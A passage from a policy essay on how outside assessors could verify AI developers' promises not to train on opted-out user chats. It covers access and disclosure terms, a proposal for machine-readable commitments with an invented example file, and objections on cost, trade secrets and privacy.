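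OpenAI has also described a format that would suit data-use commitments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that can be tested with evidence, with its conditions, assumptions and limits written down. If OpenAI wrote T this way, it would have to name the models covered and list the exceptions.

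How much the public learns depends on the terms of access. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside testers signed non-disclosure agreements and that it reviewed and approved what they published. Apollo's new terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are more generous. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That restriction could matter a good deal when checking deletion, since an engineer's remark may be the only clue that a forgotten copy exists.

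The pilot's access also appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

Anthropic's arrangement has already produced one published example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessors were free to share their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. This would matter less for T, because "we searched the training set and found no opted-out chats" is a simpler finding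 than an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. It would still help to know how the assessors searched and which datasets they saw.

Assessors may sometimes have to disclose confidential information. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 allow disclosures required by law or a court order, and Curi reports that the FTC plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If those organisations include assessors, investigators might obtain material that the assessors couldn't publish.

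### Should the law require machine-readable commitments?

A law could go beyond summaries and require developers to publish each commitment in a form that software can check, and to keep evidence that they followed it. For T, the published part might look like this invented example:

```
promise:     no_training_on_opted_out_chats
models:      [chatbot, scorers, safety_classifiers]
applies_to:  chats sent after the user opts out
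exceptions:  [rated_chats]
valid_from:  2027-01-01
evidence:    hash of each training set and its lineage record
```

Such a file would commit the developer to one interpretation of its promise before any dispute began. A regulator could use it as a list of what to ask for, and a journalist could compare two versions and see that an exception had been added. Developers are unlikely to publish one voluntarily, just as few websites adopted P3P. A developer that listed its exceptions so plainly would also look worse than a competitor that kept them on a help page.

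The most obvious objection is cost, which varies a lot. Five people set up Grok for Bing's data, while Meta has spent years building and redesigning Policy Zones. A company that has never labelled its data would have to start with its oldest and messiest tables. Lawmakers could limit the requirement to the largest developers, which already have data catalogues and, in Europe, must already be able to demonstrate compliance. Small companies that use a large developer's model would mostly need to report which model they use and what they log.

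Developers also object that evidence would reveal trade secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that model weights are expensive to produce and that their owners have strong reasons to control access. The mix of data in a training set is valuable too. xAI sued California over its training-data law in December 2025, arguing that the required disclosures would expose trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold lineage records from the public, but a weaker one for not keeping records at all. The public file above contains a promise and a hash, neither of which would help a competitor much, and the developer could show the underlying records to a regulator or auditor in confidence.

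Keeping evidence can threaten privacy. A complete lineage record shows everywhere a person's chat has been, which would be useful to a thief or to the other side in a divorce case. Keeping deleted text to prove what was deleted defeats the purpose of deleting it. The evidence should therefore contain random identifiers and times rather than text, and it should expire. Plain hashes of the chats aren't a safe substitute, because someone who can guess a short message can hash the guess and look for a match. Even a careful log will contain some information that would otherwise not exist, and the preservation order shows that a court can stop a company from deleting logs on schedule.

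The most serious objection is that developers would respond by promising less. Deception law punishes false statements, so a company that promises nothing faces little risk under it. King and colleagues' findings suggest that Meta's users, for example, have no commitment like T that anyone could enforce. If precise promises became riskier, lawyers would have more reason to write "may". A rule about format alone wouldn't prevent this, because a vague entry such as `purpose: improve_services` is still machine-readable.

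It would be better for the law to set the questions. Every large developer would have to state whether it trains on the chats of users who object, which models that covers, which exceptions apply and how long it keeps each kind of copy. A developer could still give an answer that users dislike, but it couldn't avoid the subject or answer "sometimes". The EU's template already includes a crude version of this in its question about user interactions, and adding opt-outs and exceptions would be a modest change. Some developers might then admit to training on everything. Disclosure rules can't stop that training, so guaranteeing users an opt-out would take a law that requires one.
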